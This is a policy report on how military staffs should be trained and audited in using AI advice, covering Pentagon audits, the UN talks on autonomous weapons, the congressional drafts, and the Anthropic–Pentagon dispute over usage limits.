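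A training standard can consist of steps and still leave room for judgment, even if judgment itself can't be reduced to steps. The outline for a company attack lists steps but leaves the captain to decide where to put the machine guns and when to move. Similarly, a standard for AI advice can require officers to compare a suggested route with another source and let them choose the source.

Armies also score judgment more directly, in shoot or no-shoot drills. A soldier faces a series of figures, some armed and some holding something harmless, and has a moment to decide whether to shoot each one. The observer counts harmless figures shot and threats missed. No list of steps could cover every way of holding a pistol, but trainers know which figures are armed, so they can score the decision without describing how the soldier should reach it. Wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting an AI system's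 advice are the same two kinds of error.

The drill works because trainers agree beforehand on the right answer for each figure, but it does not test whether the soldiers should have entered the building. The brigade's standard has the same weakness. It would show whether officers noticed that a barracks had become a school, but not whether a commander should strike a real barracks next to a school. For that kind of choice, trainers would need the same paired problems or expert raters that an operational test would need.

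The Army has sometimes scored the process instead. Older lists of officers' individual tasks include applying an "ethical decision-making process". An observer can see whether an officer identified the people affected and considered alternatives, but the officer can complete every step and still choose badly. A standard for AI advice therefore needs the limits on errors as well as the four steps in the table.

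### Will crews learn to look for planted errors?

Crews will learn to look for planted errors, which is partly the purpose of the training. An officer who was fooled by a false travel time in an exercise may measure the next route more readily. But officers may also learn only to spot the kinds of errors that exercises plant, without learning to check the system's output in general.

They could do this by learning how many errors to expect. Suppose a cell has found three errors, has rejected nothing else, and knows that there are five. If it rejected three more recommendations at random, it would have a 33% chance of catching a fourth error while staying within the two sound recommendations it may reject. The rule on grounds prevents this, because a guess has no evidence behind it. Trainers should also vary the number of errors and sometimes plant none, so that a cell cannot stop looking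 once it has found five. The pass mark would then have to be a percentage over several exercises.

A harder problem is that a quarter of the advice in the test is wrong, so officers will be more alert than they are with a tool that errs 3% of the time. Trainers could measure the difference by planting two or three unannounced errors in an ordinary staff exercise some months after a cell receives its GO. If cells that caught 80% of errors in the test caught only 40% later, the commander would know that the test overstated their everyday performance. Trainers should plant errors only in exercises, since one in a real operation could kill someone.

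### When a correct refusal looks slow

A training standard that rewarded speed would wrongly favour an officer who accepts a target in 20 seconds over one who takes 12 minutes to establish that the same target is now a school. The faster officer appears more efficient because the slower one gives the commander no target to strike.

The invented standard gives no credit for finishing before the 45 minutes are up. A cell that takes 44 minutes and catches five errors does better than one that takes ten minutes and catches three. Speed still matters, because recommendations the cell does not reach count against it.

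Sometimes the right response is to wait, such as when new images of a target are due at noon. The observer could score waiting as a rejection of the advice. If the advice was wrong and the officer had named the missing evidence, the delay would count as a catch. If the advice was sound, the delay would use up part of the officer's allowance for mistaken rejections. This would discourage officers from waiting unless they expected the new evidence to matter.

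A training standard cannot protect careful officers if, outside the exercise, their commander praises only fast ones. That pressure also matters in deciding who should write the task.

### Who would own the task

In the U.S. Army, "responsible proponents", the schools or centres in charge of each subject, develop, approve and publish evaluation outlines. Fort Leavenworth in Kansas is the obvious place for a task on checking AI plans, because it is a centre for the Army's planning doctrine and has the directorate that publishes the guides to writing outlines. The proponent would have to decide how many errors a staff may miss.

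Another possible owner of the standard is the Autonomous Warfare Command, which does not exist yet. Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026, with "service-like authorities" to speed up the adoption of drones and robots. He also said the military departments were introducing new frameworks for specialist jobs in autonomy (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each service will have a component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). A memorandum of 1 October orders the creation of an Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (Scanlon, 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*).

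The joint command's planned role mainly concerns unmanned systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a mission to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". The memorandum, dated 30 November, gave the project team until 4 December to direct the services on career fields for robotics. The memorandum aims for a first operational capability by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon is seeking legislation to give the command its powers. Neither the announcement nor the reported milestones mention training for staff officers who receive advice from software.

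The command's early measure of success is also a poor fit. Project Agincourt, the team setting up the command, intends to judge itself by how quickly solutions to operational problems are fielded, according to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Its leaders added that "urgency does not excuse imprecision", which a trainer could cite in favour of a strict pass mark. But an organisation that judges itself on speed has little reason to write a test that might keep a new tool out of a headquarters until the staff can catch its errors.

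The command's remit could widen to include targeting software. CSIS wants this software to count as a weapon system and to be brought into the force through doctrine, tactics and training. If the Pentagon agreed, the new command might take on the software that ranks targets for a brigade, but probably not the language model that drafts the brigade's supply plan. The same four officers could then have a separate set of training tasks for each tool, even though they use both on one screen.

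A better division would leave planning tasks with Fort Leavenworth and its counterparts in the other services, and give the new command the tasks for drone and robot crews. US Cyber Command is a partial precedent, since it sets common training standards for cyber teams that the services supply. The new command could also collect the errors that AI tools make in every service and pass them to the people who write exercises, because an Army school will rarely see the mistakes of a tool that only the Navy uses. Fort Leavenworth could write a first version of the standard and try it on a few brigade staffs without waiting for the command or for the Senate bills that would require training.

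## Have auditors found the principles in units and courses?

A limited search found no public audit that measured how operators handle AI advice. Auditors have reviewed the offices that write the Pentagon's AI rules, projects that build its AI tools, and one intelligence agency's adoption of Maven. They found late policies, too few staff and uneven attention to the department's guidance. They did not test what happens in a brigade headquarters or a classroom, so the lack of bad findings about units and courses is not evidence that either is doing well.

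### Ten projects out of 378

The newest review also looked further below the policy offices than the others did. On 14 October 2026, Congress's auditor, GAO, reported on how the Pentagon carries out responsible AI, at the request of a 2024 Senate report. The department had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026. GAO compared some of them with six responsible AI "tenets", such as warfighter trust. A deputy secretary's memorandum set out the tenets in 2021 to put the five ethical principles into practice.

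GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one project each, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the officials who answered as helping to build tools for tasks such as identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. Most had taken "at least initial steps" to follow the tenets, but some of their other answers were harder to interpret.

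| Answer | Officials, of 10 | What it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| The team had identified risks of using the tool in operations | 6 | The team did careful work, since the toolkits ask teams to look for risks. The other four may have safe tools, or may not have looked yet. |
| The project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets | 4 | Testers may have no requirement on users' proficiency to test against. |
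| The official did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the tool after deployment | 3 | Nobody may notice if users' skills decline or the tool gets worse. |

EconoTimes states the second answer more strongly, saying that no requirement matched the tenets. The difference matters because a project with one unaligned requirement may still have a good requirement on training.

The officials were describing their own projects and had some reason to present them well, so their four admissions are stronger evidence than the general report of initial steps. But ten projects are too few to represent all 378. Even if GAO had picked them at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some projects were at an early stage, when a team may reasonably not know who will monitor its tool.

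Czyz said of the tenets, "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day". The department had signalled that projects should follow them, but had not made them an instruction. An auditor can therefore report that a project ignored the tenets, but not that it broke a rule.

### Three people and a council

The officials told GAO that better access to expertise would help them apply the guidance. Much of that expertise should come from the Responsible AI Division of CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, which helps manage education on the guidelines. The division received authority for ten posts in 2023 and had filled three by February 2026. GAO reported that the department was "unlikely to fill vacant positions". If the three staff divided the 378 uses of AI equally, each would cover 126 and have less than two working days a year for each use.

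The division does not have to visit every project, because the 2022 strategy left most of the work to the services and agencies. Still, these audits come closest to examining courses when they look at the division's staffing. GAO counted the people who support education on the principles, but the published accounts of its survey include no measure of what students learned.

The Responsible AI Working Council, the services' main forum for sharing solutions, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes GAO's report. Officials from four parts of the department said they had problems during that time that "would have benefited from collaboration". Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating tasks from the 2022 strategy, and Air Force officials struggled to learn from other organisations' practices while setting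 up their own governance.

CDAO officials blamed the gap in the council's meetings on other priorities, including their toolkit for generative AI. CDAO released that toolkit in December 2024, so work on it explains the start of the gap better than the eight months after the release. The council has met again since August 2025, but it still has no charter that sets out who does what.

### Policies that were not there

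In November 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG) published *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office*, which covered only policy offices. The review was meant to assess both the rules that CDAO wrote and the AI it bought and developed, but the evaluators found the rules unfinished and left the AI for a possible later review. They interviewed officials in four headquarters offices and read policies, drafts and meeting records.

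The department still lacked basic documents. A deputy secretary's memorandum had required a directive defining CDAO's role by 1 June 2022, but the directive was still a draft two years later. An accompanying instruction and a plan for the department's 2023 AI strategy were also drafts. More than 60 official documents still belonged to four offices that CDAO had absorbed in 2022, and the new drafts would have cancelled or incorporated only six of them. An instructor looking for the AI rules that applied could have found a document belonging to an office that no longer existed.

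The evaluators also recorded that CDAO and the Pentagon's chief information officer disagreed about the meaning of "digital infrastructure", which was undefined, and that both worried their responsibilities overlapped. Since two senior offices disagreed about that term, instructors working separately are unlikely to give "appropriate judgment" the same meaning.

CDAO neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations. It argued that guidance it had already emailed served as the missing plan. It agreed it was "credible" that the department might not be getting the full benefits of AI, but blamed the department's silos. The inspector general declined to add that explanation to the report for lack of evidence.

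GAO had reached similar results in earlier reviews:

- In March 2022 GAO reviewed the department's AI strategy and made seven recommendations.
- In June 2023 GAO found that parts of the department were already using AI although no department-wide guidance existed on buying it. GAO also asked 13 private companies how they buy AI.
- In December 2023 GAO found that the department could not fully identify its AI workforce or the positions that need AI skills.

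The workforce finding matters most to trainers, because a department that does not know which positions need AI skills cannot know whom to train or how many of those people have passed a test. It is unclear whether a staff captain who uses a chatbot for planning would count as part of the AI workforce.

In these cases auditors looked for a document or a list and found it missing or incomplete, but they did not examine skills.

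GAO's work in the past year has come closer to practice but has not examined the people who use AI systems. In December 2025 GAO described visits to three military test organisations, but it was assessing test policies and plans. In 2026 it published in-depth reviews of 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including the Pentagon. It recommended that all four systematically collect lessons from such purchases, and all four agreed. Errors that users failed to catch would be among the most useful lessons.

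### The classified review of Maven

Inspectors have examined one tool that advises on targets, Maven. The inspectors general of the Pentagon and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images and runs part of Maven, issued a joint evaluation on 10 February 2026, 18 days before the war with Iran began. The full report is classified. According to the short public summary in the NGA inspector general's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), the objective was to assess how effectively the agency had integrated Maven into its work and fielded it to the Pentagon.

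The inspectors' findings were largely favourable. NGA had made "significant progress", promoted awareness of Maven, and begun to bring it into operational use among its analysts and at the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American campaigns. But the inspectors criticised the lack of a formal process for prioritising Maven's current and future AI functions.

Awareness and use measure adoption. An agency could do well on both while its analysts accepted most of the boxes that the software wrongly drew around ordinary trucks. The public summary does not cover how analysts handle such errors. The classified text may, but its stated objective gives little reason to expect it.

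In March 2026 NGA's inspector general began work on two management alerts with classified objectives, on the agency's support to combatant commands and to "the Targeting Enterprise". Inspectors may therefore have looked at how people use AI-generated targets, but the public cannot know, and a trainer outside those organisations could not learn from the results.

### Two British committees

A House of Lords committee examined AI in weapon systems in *Proceed with Caution*, and the government responded in February 2024 (UK Government, *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords*, 2024). The House of Commons Defence Committee then examined skills and industry in *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence*. When Emma Lewell-Buck, a Labour member of the committee, presented that report to the Commons in January 2025, she said it was "not focused on the ethical questions"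 because the Lords had covered them (Parallel Parliament, *Developing AI Capacity and Expertise in UK Defence*, 2025). The government replied on 4 April (House of Commons Defence Committee, *3rd Special Report*, 2025).

Neither committee could check whether units follow JSP 936, the British rulebook on AI. The Lords finished their inquiry before the ministry issued it in November 2024, and the Commons report came out only two months later. The Lords inquiry was also about weapons, so it left out most advisory software.

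The British evidence on putting the rulebook into practice comes mainly from the ministry itself, whose officers reported a shortage of qualified people. An outside auditor would have more to examine in Britain than in the United States, because JSP 936 requires auditable yearly statements.

### What became of the recommendations

The Pentagon has accepted many of these recommendations, at least in part, and has closed some by publishing a document.

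| Recommendation | Department's reply | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GAO, March 2022: improve the AI strategy | Agreed | Closed after the department issued a new strategy in November 2023 |
| GAO, December 2023: assign responsibility and a timeline for defining the AI workforce, and update the staffing plan (three recommendations) | Partly agreed | At least one still open in September 2025 |
| DoD OIG, November 2024: publish a plan for the AI strategy | Neither agreed nor disagreed | Closed when CDAO supplied the plan |
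| DoD OIG, November 2024: approve the CDAO directive and the AI instruction | Neither agreed nor disagreed, but promised the instruction | Open in June 2026 |
| Joint Maven evaluation, February 2026: write down a process for fielding and sustaining Maven's AI | Not public | Listed as open |
| GAO, October 2026: define the council's roles and meetings, and address the staff shortage | Agreed | Not carried out by 22 October 2026 |

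The last row is weak evidence of reluctance because only eight days had passed since publication. The department did not answer NPR's question about when it would act. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier AI recommendations, which suggests the department had not already done so.

The open recommendation from 2024 could affect users more than the others. The inspector general will close it only when the directive and the instruction have both been issued and contain "key foundational AI terminology". GAO's October report refers to a CDAO directive that is already in force, so probably only the instruction is still to come. The instruction could define human judgment for advisory tools, although the recommendation doesn't require it.

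In June 2026 DoW OIG opened its *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) to find out which recommendations from five earlier reports have not been carried out. Two of the five reports concern quantum technologies, and two are classified, including the Maven report. The evaluators plan to work at three Pentagon offices and NGA and may add other sites. They are again checking whether headquarters followed inspectors' recommendations.

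CDAO's new name, the Super Intelligence Office, may complicate matters because GAO addressed its October recommendations to CDAO. The inspector general has listed documents that still named abolished offices, which shows that such outdated references can last a long time.

### Asking users, or watching them

There is little evidence from users, and it is informal. The GenAI.mil users who told DefenseScoop that they lacked clear limits, and the three captains who wrote about Fort Polk, described real difficulties. But they chose to speak, so their views may not be typical, and the captains had helped organise the work they described.

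A survey of about 400 randomly chosen officers could estimate the share who know the principles, normally to within five percentage points. That would be a fair test of whether courses pass on the text. It would not test whether officers can apply the principles, since an officer who can recite all five may still copy a false travel time into an order.

Auditors could learn more from the logs of prompts and outputs that the Army requires system owners to keep. Suppose a team compared 100 AI drafts from those logs with the final versions and found that 15 of the drafts' 60 errors had survived. Users would have let through 25% of the errors, with a margin of roughly 16% to 37%. The figure would describe ordinary work by people who did not know anyone would check it.

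Auditors normally compare what they find with a criterion, such as a law, a deadline or a written procedure. The policy reviews mostly had one. The inspector general, for example, could call the CDAO directive late because a memorandum had set a date. The team would have no such criterion, because no American text sets an acceptable rate of uncaught errors. It could report the figure of 25% but could not call it a failure. It could recommend that the department set a rate, as GAO recommended that the department define the council's roles.

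Whether auditors look for the principles in units and courses depends largely on who requests the review. GAO examined responsible AI because a Senate report directed it to review the implementation and oversight of the department's guidance, and it focused much of its work on offices and projects. A request to review how staffs use AI recommendations would send GAO's auditors to a headquarters during an exercise.

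## Should "appropriate" stay open or be replaced by fixed rules?

An open word like "appropriate" works in high-level policy only if somebody also writes narrower rules for particular weapons, tools and tasks. In 2026, UN negotiators and members of the US Congress both tried to attach such rules to a broad phrase about the human role. The negotiators kept a broad phrase but deleted several of the rules. Congress had two competing drafts, and a news search in early December found no final text.

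### Rules and standards

"Appropriate levels of human judgment" is what lawyers call a standard, like "drive with care", rather than a rule, like "do not exceed 50". The author of a rule decides in advance what people must do, while under a standard a police officer or a court decides afterwards whether a particular driver took enough care.

A rule can produce a bad result in a case its author did not foresee. In 1927 US Supreme Court Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that at a railway crossing, a driver who could not otherwise be sure that no train was coming must stop and get out to look. Seven years later the court abandoned that rule in a case where parked boxcars had blocked a truck driver's view. Justice Benjamin Cardozo wrote that getting out could be useless or even dangerous, because a train might arrive while the driver was walking back to the truck.

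A standard adapts to such cases, but the people applying it have to decide what it means. Two officers can read "appropriate" differently, and neither can know beforehand whether a superior will agree. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules take more work to write than standards but less to apply, so a rule is worth writing when the same situation comes up often. By that reasoning, a rule suits checking travel times, which staffs do in every plan, better than deciding whether to commit the reserve early, which is different each time.

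Suppose a targeting cell has a list of 200 entries, and ten of the buildings have changed use since somebody recorded them, as the school in Minab had. Eight of those ten are among the 40 entries with no image from the last 30 days. The cell could follow a rule to hold back every entry without a recent image, or a standard that information must be "appropriately current".

| | Changed buildings caught, of 10 | Sound entries held back, of 190 |
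|---|---|---|
| Rule, any officer | 8 | 32 |
| Standard, careful officer | 9 | 5 |
| Standard, hurried officer | 3 | 1 |

If half the officers are careful, the standard catches six changed buildings on average, two fewer than the rule, but holds back only three sound entries, compared with 32 under the rule. The standard catches more than the rule only if more than five in six officers are careful. The choice therefore depends on how many officers are careful, and on whether holding back an entry means losing a target or just waiting for a new photograph.

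Fixed rules can also become an excuse for doing the minimum. If officers must spend at least two minutes on each target, two minutes may become the usual time, even for a target that needs 20.

### The American case for an open term

The United States defended the open term in an August 2018 working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons. It argued that no fixed level of human judgment suits every context, because the right level varies by weapon, by kind of warfare and even by function within the same weapon. Computers perform some of those functions better than people do.

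The paper also explained why American policy refers to judgment rather than control. An operator could control every aspect of a weapon yet exercise little judgment, pressing a button by reflex to approve each strike it recommends. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes the judgment that the Pentagon requires as human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon.

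The button example also creates a problem for the Pentagon, because if operators can approve strikes without using judgment, somebody has to find out how often they do.

In 2026 American diplomats relied more on the argument that international law already provides a framework for warfare. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States favoured guidelines and proposed five more years of talks towards a non-binding agreement. The law of war does depend heavily on standards. It forbids attacks that would cause civilian harm "excessive" in relation to the military advantage, and no treaty sets a numerical threshold. But commanders, lawyers and courts have spent decades working out some of what "excessive" means in manuals and published judgments. The Pentagon has published no reviews that do the same for "appropriate".

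Congress gets more information than the public does. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, so they should know whether the update that NSPM-11 ordered exists. The Pentagon must also report to them every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Even a short public summary of those reports would start to show what the Pentagon considers appropriate.

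### The case for firmer limits

Many states and campaigners prefer "meaningful human control". *Statement on Box V* (2026), by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, argues that meaningful accountability is possible only with such control, and that users' functional understanding of a system is a key part of that control. On this view, a commander who cannot tell how a weapon will behave cannot fairly be held accountable for what it does.

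*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21, explains a distinction Pakistan drew at the UN talks between human judgment and human control. Judgment means deciding questions such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Control is the ability to act on the answers by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its target. A lieutenant who realises ten minutes after launch that a village is occupied, but cannot recall the drone, has judgment without control. An operator who presses the button by reflex has control but does not exercise judgment. A text that requires only judgment or only control would address only one of these failures.

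"Meaningful" is as open as "appropriate", however, and a tester could not measure either. The critics' proposals differ more in what they add to the phrase. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls for two fixed rules in any treaty. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people or are triggered by their presence. The other would let autonomous weapons attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars.

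The second rule excludes things that are military targets only because of how somebody is using them. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to ordinary service before the strike. A weapon that recognises buses could not detect the change. The problem doesn't arise with a tank, which is a military target by nature. A drawback of the rule is that an autonomous weapon could not attack a bridge that an enemy column is about to cross. But the limit would apply only to autonomous weapons, so an officer could still choose to strike the bridge with an ordinary missile.

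The ban on targeting people is harder to defend as a rule for every case. An automatic gun protecting an isolated outpost, with no civilians for miles, might cause little harm that a human gunner would have avoided. But the ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces, criminals or terrorists would acquire them. The disagreement is partly about whether states would keep an exception for such outposts narrow.

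### How the UN text lost its detail

Talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. A group of government experts (GGE) spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. Its *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", an open phrase, but also recommended that states set more specific limits on the types of targets and on the duration, area and number of attacks that a weapon may carry out by itself.

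The text gave no figures, but each state could have set its own. A commander could then have ordered a drone to attack only tanks, inside a marked area, for two hours, and no more than three times. Trainers could teach those limits, and testers could check whether the drone kept to them.

In August 2026 the ICRC urged states to keep this level of detail. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, its chair later told a United Nations meeting. Hankyoreh 21 compared the report with a June draft and found several provisions missing.

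| Provision in the June 2026 draft | Objections that Hankyoreh 21 reports |
|---|---|
| A ban on using an autonomous weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires | Israel argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess harm from the available information, not a forecast of the weapon's effects. The United States called the clause redundant. |
| A duty to make such weapons sufficiently predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | Russia, India and Israel found some of the terms unclear. Turkey called absolute predictability unrealistic for AI that learns. |
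| A limit on the number of attacks a weapon may make by itself | None reported |

In response to the complaint that the terms were unclear, a representative of the University of Nottingham told the meeting that engineers already used them. The representative defined traceability as recording, keeping and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and actions. A tester could check for this by asking for the record of one attack. Pakistan replied to Turkey that nobody was asking for absolute predictability. Austria objected that no delegation had previously challenged the clause on anticipating effects. The group could have adopted definitions, but it dropped the terms.

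Delegations also disagreed about word order. The June draft referred to "human judgement and control", while others wanted "control and human judgement". Portugal and Pakistan were among those who defended the first version, because the second could allow a machine to do the controlling. The second version seems to have been adopted, since Turkey used it when describing the text on the final day. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Turkey understood "control and human judgment" to set no new legal standard, and "must" to reflect only duties that each state already has.

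The group's chair clarified for the record that whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on what it can do, not on its purpose or primary function. On that reading, a drone that can attack by itself counts even if its owner's procedures require an operator to approve every attack. The category in Directive 3000.09, by contrast, depends partly on how a force intends to use the weapon.

The treaty's members met in November to decide what to do with the text. During the meeting, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. Britain, France and Germany proposed negotiating an instrument without first settling whether it would be binding, according to a Human Rights Watch official quoted by Reuters in The Straits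 Times.

The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward and a mandate to begin drafting, in a release quoted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Both descriptions can be true, because states can spend two years drafting a text without agreeing to be bound by it.

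In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged the September text a sufficient basis for negotiations, although the text did not reflect all the progress made. But the next drafters will also need consensus, so any one state can block a specific limit. This favours broad phrases such as "human judgement", which each state can read in its own way. Such an agreement also would not help a brigade staff with its planning tool, since the talks concern weapons that attack by themselves.

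### Kelly's bill

On 4 June, Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (S. 4682) to make the American standard more specific. The bill defines "ultimate human responsibility" as a commander's or operator's ability to exercise "informed human agency". This includes understanding the context in which a weapon operates, supervising it, stopping its use of force and ensuring that it complies with the law.

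Several of the bill's requirements are specific enough to inspect:

- Systems must keep records of target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions, in enough detail for a review after an attack.
- Operators must take regular proficiency assessments in identifying targets, assessing threats and attacking by manual methods.
- Training must include certification in "human-machine teaming, not just system operation", and retraining tied to software updates.
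- The Pentagon's testing office must certify an autonomous weapon that works without human supervision before anyone fields it.
- The same office must publish test standards within 18 months, including benchmarks for the performance of people and machines together.

The proficiency assessments would test whether operators can work without the AI system, which matters when an enemy jams it, but not whether they notice its mistakes. An officer who can recognise a tank unaided may still accept a wrong label from the system when 50 more targets are waiting. The published benchmarks could measure whether operators catch such errors if the testing office included trials with planted ones, although the office would have to write the benchmarks with far fewer staff than it had in early 2025.

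The bill would also create a central store of incident reports, including cases in which a system selected a target contrary to the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody attacked the target. Trainers could use such near misses as planted errors.

The main weakness is the phrase "when appropriate given system design", which appears four times. It qualifies the definition of ultimate human responsibility and the requirements that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it, and take manual control when an enemy interferes with it. Some exception is reasonable, because nobody can recall a weapon that must travel where no signal reaches. But as worded, the exception depends on the design that the requirements are supposed to regulate.

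One tank-hunting drone might have a radio link that lets an operator call off an attack, while the maker of another might leave out the link to save weight. The bill would clearly require a way to stop the first drone, but the second drone's maker could argue that stopping it is not appropriate given its design. The testing office's certificate would not necessarily close this gap, because the office would certify the drone against a definition with the same exception. A better exception would apply only if the testing office agreed in writing that the mission rules out a link.

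It is also unclear how far the bill covers AI that gives advice. Its requirements apply to any "artificial intelligence capability" the department operates, which could include a planning tool. But it defines ultimate human responsibility "with respect to a weapon system", and only autonomous weapons need the testing office's certificate.

### The Senate and House texts

The Senate Armed Services Committee included substantial parts of Kelly's bill in its draft of the defence authorization act for 2027, which it finished on 10 June. Arms Control Today reports that the draft combines the old phrase with the new one, requiring personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" and systems to let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The draft also requires supervision, ways to stop a weapon, manual control, records and a store of incident reports.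 It would write the directive's senior review into law, so the Pentagon could no longer drop it by revising its own policy.

The committee's draft also contains a fixed rule, which would ban the use of AI and autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A standard gets its content from cases, and a mistaken nuclear launch would do too much harm to be an acceptable way of learning. This favours a rule, even though such decisions are extremely rare and Kaplow's argument about frequency would therefore favour a standard. The ban would not cover software that advises on nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to prohibit in a separate bill.

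The House Armed Services Committee's draft, approved on 5 June, would require the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 but leave it more freedom over the content. The draft still clearly covers the brigade's tool. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the draft's clause on software that supports or influences decisions about force lists operational planning, target development, weaponeering (matching munitions to targets) and recommendations to attack. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute said this would be a "big change".

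Even that clause leaves open how much influence counts, because it covers systems intended to "materially influence" decisions. A program that ranks targets plainly does so. A chatbot that condenses 200 reports to one page could influence the decision just as much by leaving one out, although its owner might call it an office aid.

The Senate committee's draft defines the human role in more detail, but mostly in terms that suit weapons. The House committee's draft extends the directive to advice but does not settle what people must do with that advice. A final act that applied the Senate's requirements for records and testing to the House's list of tools would be stronger than either draft.

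Arms Control Today called the Senate provisions' path to final passage uncertain. By September, POGO, a group that monitors government, had described the whole act as "almost done". In October, the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers to include strong limits in it, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon raised the separate question of whether a supplier should write the fixed rules. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to permit use for "all lawful purposes". According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic was willing to adapt its usage policies but not to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's frontier AI was "simply not reliable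 enough" to power them.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar defence contractors from working with it.

The courts have reached different conclusions about the government's actions. On 26 March a federal court in California issued a preliminary injunction in Anthropic's favour, and on 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused the company's request for a stay. In August the California court found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September the appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals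 court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company sought a rehearing on 13 October. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

These rulings deal with the government's power to exclude a supplier and the company's right to speak, and they do not settle how much human judgment a weapon needs. The Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon, so the companies and officials were arguing about a future use.

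The Pentagon reasonably objects to limits written by a supplier, because a company cannot foresee every mission and does not answer to voters or the chain of command. But "any lawful use" is another open standard, so removing Anthropic's rule left a gap that the department's own rules would have to fill. Amodei's argument rests on the reliability of current systems, so a rule based on it could state what test result would lift the limit.

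### An open phrase with rules beneath it

The obvious compromise is to keep an open standard in policy and write concrete rules for each system and task. For the imagined brigade, the levels might look like this, with invented wording.

| Level | Wording | Who writes it | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Staffs exercise appropriate judgment over AI advice, and each headquarters writes down what that requires | Secretary of Defense | Every few years |
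| Tool | The planning tool shows the source and date of every bridge limit it uses | The office that runs the tool | With each new model |
| Task | Before the commander approves a plan, an officer measures the three routes it depends on most | The brigade | After an exercise shows a problem |

The task rule requires nine measurements for three plans. One officer taking 45 seconds for each measurement needs about seven minutes, so a staff with half an hour for checking can follow the rule.

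Following the rule would still sometimes be a mistake. If the enemy breaks through and the commander has four minutes to choose, the delay from measuring routes could do more harm than a wrong travel time. The brigade could let the commander skip the check if the order states that nobody measured the routes, so that the battalions know to check their own. A headquarters could also count the exceptions. If the commander skips the check in three plans out of 40, the rule is working, but 30 would mean that either the rule is unrealistic or the staff is too small.

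Critics of detailed rules worry that the rules will outlast the problems they address. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former Air Force chief information officer, supports legislative oversight of AI planning tools but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the challenge would be loosening restrictions quickly enough as AI improves. That is a good reason to keep detailed rules out of statutes, which Congress changes slowly, but a weaker objection to putting them in a brigade's procedures, which a commander can change in an afternoon.

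A few fixed limits should still be set at the top. The nuclear ban is one, because letting each headquarters decide would defeat its purpose. Limits on attacking people may be another, since weapons and habits spread between units and between countries.

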